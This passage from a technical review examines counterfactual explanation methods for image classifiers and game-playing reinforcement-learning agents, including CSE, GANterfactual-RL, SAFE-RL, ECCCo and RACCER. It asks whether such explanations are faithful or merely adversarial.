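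Accidental adversarial examples also occur in real networks. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Nakkiran, who constructed adversarial changes that don't transfer to other networks. Training on those changes did not produce a good classifier, so they apparently contained no useful pattern. Ilyas and colleagues therefore claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features.

The argument for faithfulness therefore holds for the fake ball and the fringe, but for the border pixels it holds only in the trivial sense that the agent did turn right. A fringe and an accident can look equally meaningless in a picture, and telling them apart takes further experiments, some of which use simplified games.

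### When the generator supplies the meaning

Using a generative model to draw the counterfactual can help avoid meaningless pictures, since the model has learned what real inputs look like. Altmeyer, Farmanbar and colleagues (2023) show how this can go wrong in *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals*. They trained a simple network to recognise handwritten digits and used three methods to turn a 9 into a 7. The method of Wachter and colleagues produced a picture that looked almost identical to the original 9. Another produced what looked like an adversarial example. The third, REVISE, which searches the codes of a generative model, drew a fairly convincing 7. The network classified all three as a 7 with high probability.

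Most people would prefer the convincing 7, but it may reflect the generator more than the network. The generator learned from real digits, so it tends to produce a proper 7 whether or not the network requires one to classify the image as a 7. Similarly, a viewer may think the Pacman agent changed its action because the ghost was missing, when the agent responded only to the redrawn wall.

Altmeyer and colleagues therefore separate two properties that are easy to confuse. A counterfactual x′ for the target class y⁺ is *plausible* if it could have come from the real examples of that class, and *faithful* if it could have come from the distribution that the model itself has learned:

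plausible: x′ ~ p(x | y⁺)

faithful: x′ ~ p_θ(x | y⁺)

Here, θ stands for the model's parameters. A classifier doesn't normally produce images, but its scores can define such a distribution. Altmeyer and colleagues define the *energy* of an input as the negative of the model's score for the target class, so inputs with lower energy are more probable. They draw samples by starting from random inputs and repeatedly moving them towards lower energy while adding noise. The average distance from a counterfactual to these samples measures its unfaithfulness, and the average distance to real examples of the target class measures its implausibility.

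Their method, ECCCo, searches for a counterfactual that reaches the target class while keeping three penalties small: the distance from the original input, the energy, and the model's uncertainty about the class. It needs no separate generator. On data about Californian housing, the results depended on the model under study. Lower numbers are better:

| Model | Method | Unfaithfulness | Implausibility |
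|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks | REVISE | 3.96 | 0.58 |
| Ordinary networks | ECCCo | 3.69 | 1.94 |
| Networks also trained to model their inputs | REVISE | 1.39 | 0.59 |
| Networks also trained to model their inputs | ECCCo | 1.40 | 0.69 |

For the ordinary networks, REVISE gave much more realistic counterfactuals, and ECCCo gave somewhat more faithful ones. For networks that had also learned what realistic inputs look like, the conflict between realism and faithfulness nearly disappeared. The evidence from images is weaker, because unfaithfulness for the simple digit network ranged only from 0.243 to 0.248 across all methods.

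This definition separates the model's contribution from the generator's, but not real dependences from accidental ones. In the linear example, the screen with the lowest energy for "right" is white wherever the weight is positive and black wherever it is negative, even in the border, where the weights are random. Lowering the energy would therefore push a counterfactual's border pixels towards this random pattern, and the result would count as more faithful.

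Applying the definition to agents raises another difficulty. Many Atari agents score each action by estimating how much reward will follow. On a screen with many pills within easy reach, "right" may score high simply because every action leads to a lot of reward. Low energy would then indicate a promising situation rather than a reason to go right. Comparing the score for "right" with the scores for the other actions would be a better starting point.

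### Training the model to have better counterfactuals

If realistic and faithful explanations conflict because of what the model has learned, the remaining option is to change the model. This is the aim of counterfactual training, which Altmeyer and colleagues proposed in January 2026. During training, the method repeatedly searches for counterfactuals of the current model and adds three terms to the usual penalty for wrong answers:

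- The energy of a real example of the target class minus the energy of the counterfactual. Reducing this term makes real examples more probable under the model and unrealistic counterfactuals less so.
- A penalty for misclassifying the slightly altered inputs that the search passes through on its way.
- A penalty on very large energies, which keeps the training stable.

They compared this with ordinary training on nine datasets: four artificial ones, four tables of real data and a set of handwritten digits. The counterfactuals were 6 to 59 per cent closer to real examples on seven of the datasets, and their closeness did not change significantly on the other two. The gain in robustness usually came with little loss of accuracy on unaltered data.

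Accuracy fell substantially on one credit dataset, though, and Altmeyer and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model got part of its accuracy from meaningless associations. If those associations helped on new data, they fit Ilyas and colleagues' description of useful features that people can't see. On the digits, with some pixels held fixed, counterfactuals required changes that were 35 per cent larger, probably because the ordinary model had adversarial shortcuts that needed smaller changes. Searches also failed more often on some datasets. On census data, validity, the share of counterfactuals that reached the target class, fell from 99 to 68 per cent. Lower validity can be a good sign if the counterfactuals that the search no longer finds were adversarial.

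Altmeyer and colleagues tested only classifiers, and their method needs real examples of the target class. For an agent, these could only be states where it currently goes right, which change as it learns. Someone could instead take the examples from a finished agent and train a new policy to imitate that agent, but the explanations would then describe the new policy, which may have different reasons for the same actions. Korkmaz's brightness results are another reason for caution, because a policy that no longer responds to one kind of meaningless change may have become more sensitive to another.

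## How are counterfactual game images made, and do they change the agent's action?

The most direct way to make a counterfactual image is to search over the pixels of the original. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021) tried this on Atari screens in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, using a method built for classifiers. Even after they searched at length for good settings, the images were either identical to the original or covered in "snow", much like the scattered specks in the linear example. They therefore trained a separate network to draw whole screens, and the best-known later methods for game images do the same. The drawn image has to look like the game, and the agent has to respond to it with the target action. The methods differ mainly in how training enforces the second requirement.

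### Drawing a screen from action probabilities

Olson and colleagues call their method Counterfactual State Explanations, or CSE. It treats the agent as two parts. Most of the agent's network turns the last four frames into 256 numbers, z, and a final layer turns z into a probability for each action, p(z). The agent stays fixed while the method trains four other components:

- An encoder E compresses the current frame s into 16 numbers, E(s).
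- A discriminator D tries to predict the action probabilities from E(s).
- A generator G redraws the frame from E(s) and the action probabilities.
- An autoencoder compresses z into 128 numbers, w, and expands w back into z.

The generator's penalty is the squared difference between the redrawn frame and the real one:

‖G(E(s), p(z)) − s‖²

With this penalty alone, the generator learned to ignore the probabilities, because E(s) already held everything it needed. The encoder therefore gets a second penalty, which removes from E(s) whatever reveals the action:

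−λ H(D(E(s)))

H is the entropy of the discriminator's prediction, which is highest when the prediction gives every action the same probability. Once E(s) no longer reveals the agent's next action, the generator has to get that information from p(z).

To make a counterfactual, the method keeps E(s) and changes the probabilities. Simply setting the target action's probability to 1 could give the generator an input unlike any it met in training, so the method searches among the codes w instead. It starts from w₀, the code of the present state, and uses gradient descent to reduce

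‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − p(a′))

The first term keeps the code close to its starting value. The second falls as the target action a′ becomes more likely. In an ordinary autoencoder, many codes would decode to values of z that the agent's network never produces. CSE uses a *Wasserstein autoencoder*, which has fewer such codes because its training also keeps codes close to a fixed distribution. When Olson and colleagues passed z through this autoencoder at every step of a game, the agent's average score stayed the same.

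The generator then draws the counterfactual from the old E(s) and the new probabilities. The search makes the target action more likely inside the agent's network, but the finished picture may not have that effect, because nothing in the method's training feeds the picture back to the agent. For many target actions, the picture did not change at all, so Olson and colleagues showed people the target action that required the largest change in w.

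Very little of the internal change reaches the picture, because the generator receives only the resulting probabilities. For Space Invaders, these are six numbers, which together with 16 from the encoder give the generator 22 numbers from which to draw the whole screen. It minimises its squared-error penalty by drawing the average of all training frames that fit those numbers. The picture therefore shows what the screen usually looks like when the agent favours a′, which may not be what makes the agent favour it. In Crazy Climber, a game about scaling a building, one counterfactual puts the climber's legs in the posture for moving up. The generator would draw that posture whether it prompts the agent to climb or just accompanies climbing.

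The size of the change in the image depends partly on the explainer's settings. A low λ produces almost invisible changes, while a high λ distorts the screen. Olson and colleagues used a λ of 50 for most agents, but 100 for a deliberately flawed agent so that its counterfactuals would change visibly. A large change in the image is therefore weak evidence that a large change was needed to alter the agent's action.

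Generators tend to lose small objects such as bullets, because a bullet adds little to the total error compared with thousands of background pixels. CSE counters this by ignoring errors of up to 2 of the 255 colour levels in any pixel. This helps preserve bullets, but it also lets the whole background be off by up to two levels, a change too faint to see. Huang and colleagues seriously harmed agents' performance with even smaller changes, though they designed those changes to do so. To test whether redrawing itself matters, one could redraw frames using the original probabilities, give them to the agent and count how often its action changes.

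### Translating frames from one action to another

GANterfactual-RL borrows from programs that turn photographs of horses into photographs of zebras. Huber and colleagues sort frames by the action the agent chose, so that all the "left" frames form one set and all the "right" frames another. They then train StarGAN, an existing image-translation network, to redraw a frame from one set as a member of another. Its generator G receives a frame and a target action. Its discriminator D judges whether a frame is real and which action it belongs to. The generator has three penalties:

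- *Realism*: the penalty is high if the discriminator can tell the picture from a real frame.
- *Target action*: −log D(a′ | G(s, a′)), which is low if the discriminator assigns the picture to the target action.
- *Reconstruction*: ‖s − G(G(s, a′), a)‖, which is low if translating the picture back to the original action a restores the original frame. This penalty has ten times the weight of the one for the target action.

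Reconstruction discourages needless changes, since a pill that disappears in the first translation is hard to restore in the second.

The target action now affects the generated image directly, but the method uses the discriminator, rather than the agent, to check whether the image leads to that action. The discriminator has learned to predict the agent's actions on real frames, and its predictions may be wrong on generated ones. A pattern that makes the discriminator predict the target action therefore lowers the penalty even if the agent would act differently. The advantage is that the method needs only a record of the agent's states and actions, not access to its network.

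The quality of that record affects validity. Huber and colleagues removed duplicates, balanced the actions and left out moves the agent had made at random. For an agent trained on the game's ordinary rewards, validity was 59 per cent with these steps and 45 per cent without them.

The reconstruction penalty may also lead the generator to hide information in the counterfactual image. If the generator erases a ghost, it can restore the ghost to the right corridor only if the counterfactual image still records where the ghost was. A pattern too faint for people to see would be enough, and the agent might respond to it. Huber and colleagues don't examine whether this happens, but hiding the ghost's position this way would lower the penalty.

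### One frame copied four times

CSE and GANterfactual-RL each generate a single frame. Huber and colleagues copy that frame four times to test the agent, so nothing on the screen moves. Samadi, Koufos and colleagues (2024) object in *SAFE-RL* that this can give misleading labels and harm the discriminator's training.

In Pong, for example, suppose the ball is level with the agent's paddle, and the agent moves up if the ball is rising and down if it is falling. The last frame can look the same in both cases, so the discriminator receives identical pictures with opposite labels. The best it can do is give each action a probability of one half. The generator then cannot learn that the ball's direction matters, even if that direction is the agent's main reason for moving.

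Copying also makes the validity figures hard to interpret. Suppose that in 30 of 100 Pacman states, copying the original frame changes the agent's action, and the new actions are spread evenly over the four alternatives. Seven or eight of the 100 would then match the target without any edit. But copying can also make a good edit fail. If the agent flees only from approaching ghosts, adding a motionless ghost may have no effect. A validity of 46 per cent could therefore overstate or understate how often the edits would produce the target action in the moving game.

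SAFE-RL generates all four frames in greyscale, plus a colour version of the latest frame for human viewers. Its discriminator evaluates the frames together, so it can penalise impossible motion.

### Training on the agent's own response

SAFE-RL also uses a *saliency map*, which gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1 for how strongly it appears to influence the agent's network. The generator receives the frames s, their map m and the target action. It produces new content and a mask, and the finished picture s′ uses the new content where the mask is high and the original elsewhere. The penalties for realism and reconstruction resemble those of GANterfactual-RL. Three others are different:

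- *Target action*: −log π(a′ | s′), which is low if the agent itself gives the target action a high probability.
- *Staying within the map*: ‖(s − s′) ⊙ (1 − m)‖, where ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. Changes cost more where the saliency is low.
- *Predicting the new map*: the generator also predicts the saliency map of its own picture, and pays for any difference from the map that the agent's network actually gives.

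In one highway scene, the agent chose to speed up. The generator put cars ahead of it and in the right lane to make it change to the left lane, and surrounded it with cars to make it slow down. Samadi and colleagues conclude that the policy is rational, because sensible changes to the traffic change its decisions.

That conclusion is weaker for another of their pictures, in which a car in the right lane makes the agent stay at its present speed. The agent was already at top speed and rated "faster" and "idle" equally good. When two actions are tied, almost any change can decide between them, so we learn little from the car's effect.

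Using the agent's own response closes the gap in CSE, but it may also train the generator to produce adversarial patterns. At each training step, the gradient of the new target penalty passes back through the agent's network and shows which pixel changes would most increase the target's probability. An attacker uses the same information. In the linear example, this information would be the weights, and the most efficient way to use them was a nearly invisible change to every pixel. The realism penalty prevents this only if the discriminator detects the pattern. The saliency penalty hardly applies in salient regions, where m is close to 1, so it does little to prevent a faint pattern there. Samadi and colleagues don't test for such patterns, so this is only a possibility.

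SAFE-RL's figures show that its pictures contain many changes besides the visible ones. In Pong, the obvious change is often just a ball in a new place, yet 56 to 61 per cent of the pixels differ from the original. *Counterfactual Explainer Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning Models Using Policy Distillation* (Samadi, Koufos and colleagues, 2023) changed Pong scenes by moving the objects and redrawing the frames, which altered only 0.11 to 0.15 per cent of the pixels. Nearly all the altered pixels in SAFE-RL's Pong pictures therefore seem unrelated to any object's new position. Judging by the average size of the changes, these pixels differ from the original by only a few grey levels. The agent may respond to the ball and ignore these faint differences, or do the reverse, and the validity figures would be the same either way.

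It is also unclear how much the new target penalty contributes to validity. Samadi and colleagues switched the two saliency penalties on and off for one highway agent:

| Saliency penalties | Validity (%) | Pixels changed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 77 | 78 |
| Predicting the new map | 95 | 77 |
| Staying within the map | 81 | 55 |
| Both | 100 | 58 |

All of these versions keep the target penalty. Without either saliency penalty, SAFE-RL did only slightly better than GANterfactual-RL, which scored 74 per cent on the same agent. Most of the gain came from the penalty that trains the generator to predict the new map. The agent's network also supplies that map, so this penalty too gives the generator information about the network's inner workings, which could help it find real reasons for the agent's action or weaknesses in the network.

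### Why the validity figures disagree

Olson and colleagues did not report validity. They argued that the agent's probability for the target action is misleading, because it can be high for adversarial examples and for pictures that obviously don't come from the game. This is a good reason to distrust high validity, but low validity is still informative, because a picture that doesn't produce the target action fails as a counterfactual for that action.

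Huber and colleagues tested CSE and their own method in 2023, and Samadi and colleagues tested both again in 2024 alongside SAFE-RL. The table gives the range of validity across the agents in each test, in per cent:

| Environment | Year of test | CSE | GANterfactual-RL | SAFE-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms Pacman | 2023 | 20–28 | 46–59 | not tested |
| Ms Pacman | 2024 | 76–100 | 25–41 | 39–43 |
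| Space Invaders | 2023 | 17–18 | 53–70 | not tested |
| Space Invaders | 2024 | 71–100 | 30–35 | 46–57 |
| Pong | 2024 | 71–96 | 66–85 | 94–100 |
| Highway driving | 2024 | 81–100 | 74–78 | 99–100 |
| Roundabout driving | 2024 | training failed | 28–82 | 60–100 |

The 2023 scores for CSE are close to chance. Huber and colleagues' Ms Pacman agents had five actions and their Space Invaders agents had six, so validity would be 20 per cent and 17 per cent respectively if the targets were spread evenly over the actions and had no influence on the agent's response to the picture. CSE clearly exceeded chance for only one of the five agents, with a validity of 28 per cent. Huber and colleagues attribute the low scores to the lack of a link between the picture and the action, and to training that concentrates on keeping E(s) free of information about the action.

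A year later, the same method scored up to 100 per cent on the same two games. Samadi and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, since CSE changed the action as intended but its pictures showed "repeated scenes". A generator could reach 100 per cent validity by ignoring the original screen and using one stock picture for each action. To change the action to left, for example, it would always show the same board, whether a ghost, a wall or a distant pill had made the agent go right, so the picture could not explain any particular decision. The size of CSE's changes is consistent with overfitting. In Ms Pacman, it altered 90 to 93 per cent of the pixels, and its average change was about ten times that of SAFE-RL.

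Other differences between the tests probably contributed. Huber and colleagues kept the published training settings of CSE, while Samadi and colleagues tried several sizes for its internal codes and kept the best. The agents also came from different training runs and algorithms. Samadi and colleagues also say that users of CSE can't specify the target action, although the search described by Olson and colleagues includes one. If the 2024 tests ran CSE without a target, any change of action may have counted as a success, which is much easier to achieve than a change to a specific action.

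GANterfactual-RL's validity fell instead, from 53–70 to 30–35 per cent in Space Invaders. Its lower score in Ms Pacman may be partly due to the number of actions. Huber and colleagues had removed four redundant actions, such as "up and right", and if the later tests kept them, the agent could choose more actions other than the target. Because the two tests of the same method differed so much, a single validity figure is weak evidence of how well the method works in general.

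A generator can easily achieve high validity by replacing the whole scene, as CSE apparently did, or by adding an invisible pattern that changes the agent's action. Reporting proximity as well reveals the first method, but the second scores well on both measures.

Pictures with low validity can still be useful. The flawed Space Invaders agent could not see its own ship, because Olson and colleagues had masked that part of the screen. In the pictures they generated for it, the ship never moved, which helped people to identify the flaw. Yet when Huber and colleagues tested CSE on this agent, the method's validity was 17 per cent. CSE had apparently learned which objects tend to vary with the agent's actions over many games, which is useful information about the policy even when a picture fails to explain the decision it was made for.

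### Two submarines and a changed score

Some failures are easy to see. In Seaquest, where a submarine rescues divers and shoots at enemies, one of Olson and colleagues' counterfactuals contains two submarines, although no training frame had two. The squared-error penalty is a likely cause. If the frame's code indicates one position and the new action probabilities indicate another, drawing a submarine in both places can give a smaller error than drawing it only in the wrong one.

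In Pong, Samadi and colleagues found that CSE drew two paddles, faded the ball and changed the score from 7–0 to 7–1. On the highway, GANterfactual-RL moved a car off the road, and at the roundabout it faded out cars that seemed irrelevant to the decision. Saulières's survey includes a Ms Pacman example in which the counterfactual for "move left" doesn't contain the Ms Pacman character.

These pictures raise different questions about the agent. The changed score could be a side effect of redrawing, or the agent might really play differently when it is further ahead. Restoring the 7–0 while keeping the other changes would help to show which. Huber and colleagues avoided this problem by cropping the score and the life counter from the screen. The missing Ms Pacman is harder to interpret because the agent has never had to act without a character to steer. If it does go left, this may only show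 how its network behaves on impossible input.

Olson and colleagues report that small objects, such as bullets in Space Invaders, occasionally vanish from their generated images. A viewer may conclude that the agent was dodging a bullet when the generator failed to draw it. A missing bullet can mislead people more than an error like a second submarine, because many real Space Invaders screens don't have that bullet.

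### Moving objects instead of redrawing pixels

The 2023 method by Samadi and colleagues avoids searching among images by using *policy distillation*, which trains a small network (the student) to imitate a larger one (the teacher). The teacher is the agent, which acts on images. The student acts on a short list of numbers that describe the same scene: the positions and speeds of the cars, or the positions of the ball and paddles in Pong.

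The method trains the student to match the teacher's preferences among the actions. It then uses Wachter and colleagues' search to look for a small change to the student's list that leads to the target action. Finally, it draws the altered scene as images and gives them to the teacher. The counterfactual counts as valid only if the teacher changes its action to match the student's.

This produced validity of 87 to 97 per cent on the highway, 61 to 87 per cent at the roundabout and 76 to 92 per cent in Pong. These figures also depend on the weight given to reaching the target. When Samadi and colleagues reduced it from 0.99 to 0.1, validity for one highway agent fell from 97 to 22 per cent.

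For one roundabout agent, SAFE-RL reached a validity of 100 per cent and the distillation method 61 per cent, but the distillation method's explanations may be more informative. That method could only move or speed up cars, and it changed 0.5 per cent of pixels. SAFE-RL could alter any pixel and changed 48 per cent of them, so some of its extra successes may have relied on changes that have nothing to do with traffic. Errors by the student could also account for part of the gap.

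The method draws each scene afresh, so no generator can add a faint pattern to it. Every change also has a name, such as "the car ahead is closer". But the search can only find reasons that are on the list. If car colour isn't listed, no counterfactual will reveal that the teacher responds to it. The search also finds the smallest change that alters the student's action, and a smaller one might have altered the teacher's. With a suitable training penalty, the students' scores were about 93 per cent or more of their teachers', but a student can score as well as its teacher while relying on different things.

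Samadi and colleagues' claim that their method guarantees plausible scenes seems too strong. Their search penalises distance and a wrong action, but nothing in it stops two cars from overlapping.

Samadi and colleagues also fitted a decision tree to many counterfactuals to get general rules. In one rule, the agent moves right when the time to collision is below 7.34 on the left, 5.96 ahead and 9.64 on the right. The last condition is odd, because a nearby car on the right should discourage a move there. It may reflect which counterfactuals the search happened to find. But unlike a single picture, the rule predicts the agent's action in other scenes, so anyone could test it on ordinary driving.

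*Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) takes the simpler approach of removing whole objects. In Seaquest, removing a shark changes the agent's action from moving down and firing to moving down and right. Removing half of the oxygen bar makes the agent stay at the surface instead of diving. These edits are easier to interpret than a redrawn screen, provided that the other pixels don't change. However, removing objects can't show whether the agent would respond to a shark in a new place.

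In 2026, Gajcin and colleagues tested a numerical version of GANterfactual-RL on bike-sharing. It produced a counterfactual for 99 per cent of states, but this figure is not comparable with the validity scores above because they set no target action and accepted any change. The agent chooses where to collect bikes, where to take them and how many to move, which gives roughly 250 possible actions, and moving four bikes instead of five would count as a change.

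Their results also show that such a generator can change much of the input even when there are no pixels. On average, its counterfactuals altered about 26 of the 38 numbers that describe the bike scheme (69 per cent). RACCER, which searches by acting in the simulation, altered about 12 (31 per cent). But RACCER took more than three minutes for each counterfactual, while the generator, after more than 13 hours of training, took less than a millisecond.

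## Does keeping a counterfactual realistic stop it from being adversarial?

If the problem with adversarial screens is that the game would never draw them, the search could exclude such screens. Most researchers who have tried this train a generative model on real images and search only among the images it can generate. For agents, some have used a stricter method, running the simulator forward and accepting only states that the agent can reach by acting.

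### Searching a generator's codes

Goldwasser and Hooker (2025), in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks*, describe their method as "in essence generating an adversarial example on the data manifold". They call it Counterfactual Attacks. An encoder E compresses an image x into a short code z, and a generator G draws an image from a code. The search starts at z = E(x) and repeats the step

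z ← z + η ∇f(G(z))

until the model's score f for the target class is high enough. The gradient ∇f(G(z)) is the direction in which a small change to the code raises the score fastest, and η is the step size. There is no penalty for distance. The result stays near the original only because the search starts there and stops as soon as it succeeds.

The changes are easy to follow on handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, each encoded as 64 numbers. The classifier had misclassified one 6 as a 0, and the search lengthened the stroke at the top left until the classifier classified it as a 6. The search also turned a 4 into a 9 by curling and extending the left prong.

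The linear agent from earlier shows why a short code helps. Changing each of its 7,056 pixels by 3.6 grey levels was enough to flip its action. Suppose a generator's code has only 16 numbers, and each changes the screen in a direction unrelated to the agent's weights. On average, 16 such directions capture 16/7,056 of the squared length of the weights. The smallest change that flips the action is then about √(7,056/16) = 21 times as long, or 76 grey levels for a typical pixel, which is easy to see. StyleGAN, a widely used image generator, has codes of 512 numbers, which would lower the factor to 3.7 and the typical change to 13 grey levels. A generator that can draw more kinds of image therefore offers less protection.

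Goldwasser and Hooker also name the changes. For each attribute that someone has labelled in the data, such as smiling, they train a predictor and report how much its output differs between the two images. This could work for game screens too, with attributes such as "a ghost is near". But the method can't report anything that nobody has labelled, so it would miss a faint pattern in the wall.

### Going past the point where the answer changes

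A search that stops as soon as the model changes its answer may stop too early. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) points out that a classifier's learned boundary between 8s and 6s need not coincide with the true one. The classifier labels an image just on the 6 side of the learned boundary as a 6, but the image may lack the features of a real 6.

Their method is meant to separate the features of a class from everything else, such as the style of handwriting. It uses *flow matching*, which trains a network to move codes gradually from one distribution to another. In training, the method draws random noise z₀ and the code z₁ of an image that the classifier assigns to class c. It then trains the network to predict the velocity z₁ − z₀ at a point between the two, given c. The trained flow turns noise into codes of class c when run forward, and turns such codes into noise when run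 backward.

To change an 8 into a 6, the method runs the flow backward with the label 8, which removes what is typical of 8s, and then forward with the label 6. It repeats this in small steps, which blend the two classes gradually, and runs the classifier after each round. Once the classifier outputs 6, the method can stop, or it can continue with forward steps slightly larger than the backward ones, which adds more of what is typical of 6s.

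In a test on digits, 83 per cent of the counterfactuals from an ordinary search of the generator's codes reached the target class, compared with 98.7 per cent for LeapFactual and 99.1 per cent with the additional steps. An experiment on galaxy photographs is more informative about realism. Cao and colleagues trained a classifier on a fifth of the data, then added counterfactuals of the training images to the training set under their target labels. Adding counterfactuals that stopped when the classifier's answer changed lowered accuracy from 81.1 to 79.7 per cent, while adding those with the additional steps raised it to 82.4 per cent. Many of the images that lowered accuracy presumably did not show the kind of galaxy the classifier assigned them to, although they came from a generator of realistic galaxies. Such images are adversarial by Freiesleben's definition, which compares the output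 with the true label.

The additional steps are harder to justify for an agent, because a policy has no true boundary to aim for. They would make the screen more like those on which the agent usually goes right. The result may be more typical, but its typical features could come from the flow rather than from anything the agent needs in order to go right.

Another approach is to name the concept being edited in advance. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) build a layer of named concepts into a diffusion model, which makes images by removing noise step by step. Users switch a concept on or off, and the model redraws the relevant part of the image. To explain an existing agent this way, someone would still have to check that the agent responds to the concept and not to other changes made by the redrawing.

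### Attackers search the same codes

Attackers have adopted the same procedure. *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data* (2025) encodes a record, adds a change δ to the code and decodes the result, choosing δ so that a classifier errs while ‖δ‖² stays small. Apart from the penalty on ‖δ‖², this is much the same search as Goldwasser and Hooker's. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) adjusts the random noise from which a model generates an image until a detector no longer classifies the image as AI-generated, without reducing image quality. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026) searches the codes of a ready-made image model and finds changes that also fool other networks.

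*Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2018 and 2019 that had already used generative models to make adversarial examples on the manifold. These examples are realistic inputs that the model gets wrong, and every imperfect model gets some realistic inputs wrong. A search that follows the model's gradient is a good way to find them.

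An agent's mistake could be as mundane as reacting to Ms Pacman's mouth, which opens and closes as she moves. Suppose that at one junction the agent goes left when the mouth is open and right when it is closed. The two screens then form a valid, sparse counterfactual. It is also realistic because the game draws both screens, so even a flawless generator would not rule it out.

Real generators learn only an approximation of the manifold. A generator produces an image for every code, including codes that lie between those of real screens. For example, a ghost can be in the left or right corridor but never in the wall between them, yet a code halfway between those for the two screens may well produce a ghost in the wall, or two faint ghosts. The learned manifold can also miss screens that the game does produce. If the generator never learned to draw a rare bonus fruit, searching its codes will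 not reveal that the agent was after the fruit.

### A distance taken from a robust network

One could instead explain only robust models, meaning those that resist attacks. Oueslati and colleagues note that this makes the counterfactual images more coherent, but that robust models are often much less accurate. Zaher and colleagues keep the ordinary model and use a robust network only to measure distance. This puts them at odds with Browne and Swift, who held that no distance measure can distinguish explanations from attacks.

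They attribute earlier failures to three causes. Some methods treat the latent space as flat, so a straight line through it can leave the manifold. Most take small steps from a single starting point and can end in the nearest region where the classifier errs. A powerful generator can also exploit any weakness in the distance measure, producing an image that counts as close to the original but that only the classifier would place in the target class.

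Their own method, Perceptual Counterfactual Geodesics or PCG, therefore works with a whole path of images. It begins with the original image at one end and a real example of the target class at the other, say a cat and a dog, and places a series of codes z₀, z₁, …, z_T between them. It then shortens the path by minimising

E = ½ Σᵢ Σₖ (wₖ/δt) ‖hₖ(G(zᵢ₊₁)) − hₖ(G(zᵢ))‖²

Here hₖ is the activity in layer k of a robust network, wₖ adjusts for the size of the layer, and δt is 1/T. Neighbouring images on the path count as close if they produce similar activity in the robust network. After 200 steps with both ends fixed, PCG lets the dog end move for another 300 steps and adds a penalty if the classifier no longer outputs "dog" there. At intervals it cuts the path back to the point nearest the cat where the classifier still outputs "dog". The counterfactual is the image at the end of the final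 path.

The main tests used photographs of animals, faces and plant leaves, and the table gives the results for animals. VSGD follows the classifier's gradient through the codes without a distance penalty, as Counterfactual Attacks does. REVISE adds a penalty on pixel distance. RSGD and RSGD-C correct each step for the shape of the manifold, RSGD using pixel distance and RSGD-C using the classifier's own features.

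| Method | Reached target class (%) | Pixel distance | Robust distance | Semantic margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REVISE | 98 | 0.73 | 2.70 | −0.48 |
| VSGD | 92 | 1.49 | 2.90 | −0.14 |
| RSGD | 96 | 1.32 | 1.85 | 0.03 |
| RSGD-C | 94 | 1.45 | 1.75 | 0.05 |
| PCG | 95 | 1.14 | 0.31 | 0.74 |

The *semantic margin* compares each counterfactual with real images, using a second robust network's representations. It is the average distance to the 16 nearest images outside the target class minus the average distance to the 16 nearest within it, so a positive margin means the picture resembles the target class more. REVISE had the best validity (it reached the target class most often) and the best proximity (it changed the pixels least), but its pictures on average still resembled the wrong class.

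It is less clear why PCG does better. Zaher and colleagues write that the robust distance penalises adversarial directions, but the formula suggests the opposite. A pattern that the robust network barely responds to leaves hₖ almost unchanged, so it adds almost nothing to E. If the generator could draw a cat with a faint pattern that makes the classifier output "dog", that image would be an excellent solution. PCG may avoid such solutions because it starts from a real dog and works backwards, whereas the other four methods start from the cat. The comparison changes the distance and the starting point together, so it can't separate their effects. The choice of dog matters little. When Zaher and colleagues repeated the search with 15 different dogs, the results differed from one another only about a fifth as much as two random dogs do.

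A well-drawn dog, like the convincing 7 that REVISE generated, may reflect the generator more than the classifier. Zaher and colleagues report a score under the heading of faithfulness, which divides the rise in the target score by the size of the change in the classifier's last internal layer. PCG gets 0.43 and REVISE 0.09. But a classifier of this type computes its target score as a weighted sum of that layer, so the ratio is highest when the change lines up with the weights. An attack on that layer would be designed to produce the same alignment, so a high ratio can't show that the classifier responded to anything visible.

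### From photographs to policies

None of these experiments involved an agent, but the problem is almost the same for agents. A policy that plays from images is also a network that turns pixels into scores. It makes mistakes on realistic inputs, and searching a generator's codes can find them. A realistic game screen that produces the target action may therefore still be adversarial.

The semantic margin is harder to transfer to game-playing agents. It assumes that images of the target class have something in common, but the screens on which a Pacman agent goes right may include some where it flees a ghost, some where it heads for a pill, and some where a wall leaves it no choice, so being close to those screens means little. The robust networks also learned from photographs of ordinary things, and might respond only weakly to a bullet three pixels wide that decides whether the ship survives.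 Someone could train a robust network on game screens instead, but the only labels available would be the agent's own actions, so the distance might inherit the quirks it is supposed to filter out.

### Searching through the agent's actions

With agents, it is possible to do without a generator altogether. *RACCER* starts from the current state, tries out sequences of actions in the simulator, and looks for a state in which the agent would choose the target action. It rates a sequence A by three measures, all on a scale from 0 to 1 on which lower is better:

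- *Reachability* is the number of actions in A, rescaled.
- *Fidelity* is 1 − ∏ p(a), where p(a) is the probability that the agent itself would take each action in A. If the agent would take each of three actions with a probability of 0.8, this gives 1 − 0.8³ = 0.49.
- *Stochastic certainty* is 1 − P(π(s′) = a′), the chance that the agent does not choose the target action after A. RACCER estimates it by running A ten times, since the environment may respond differently each time.

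Despite its name, the fidelity measure assesses the route to the counterfactual, not whether the explanation is faithful. It is meant for cases like an agent that must pick up a red or a blue key before it can open a door, and prefers the blue one. The explanation "it would have gone to the door if it had the red key" is true but describes this agent poorly, because it rarely takes the red key.

RACCER adds up the three measures with weights, L = αR + βF + γS, and looks for the lowest total with a *tree search*. The current state is the root of the tree, and every action leads to a new branch. In each of 300 rounds, the search walks down from the root, and at each state n it takes the action a with the highest value of

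Q(n, a) + C √(ln N(n) / N(n, a))

Q is the average rating of the states that follow that action, N(n) is the number of visits to the state, and N(n, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The second term favours actions that the search has rarely tried. At the end of the walk, RACCER tries every action, rates the new states and updates the averages back along the path. Finally, it discards all states in which the agent does not choose the target action and returns the highest-rated state that remains.

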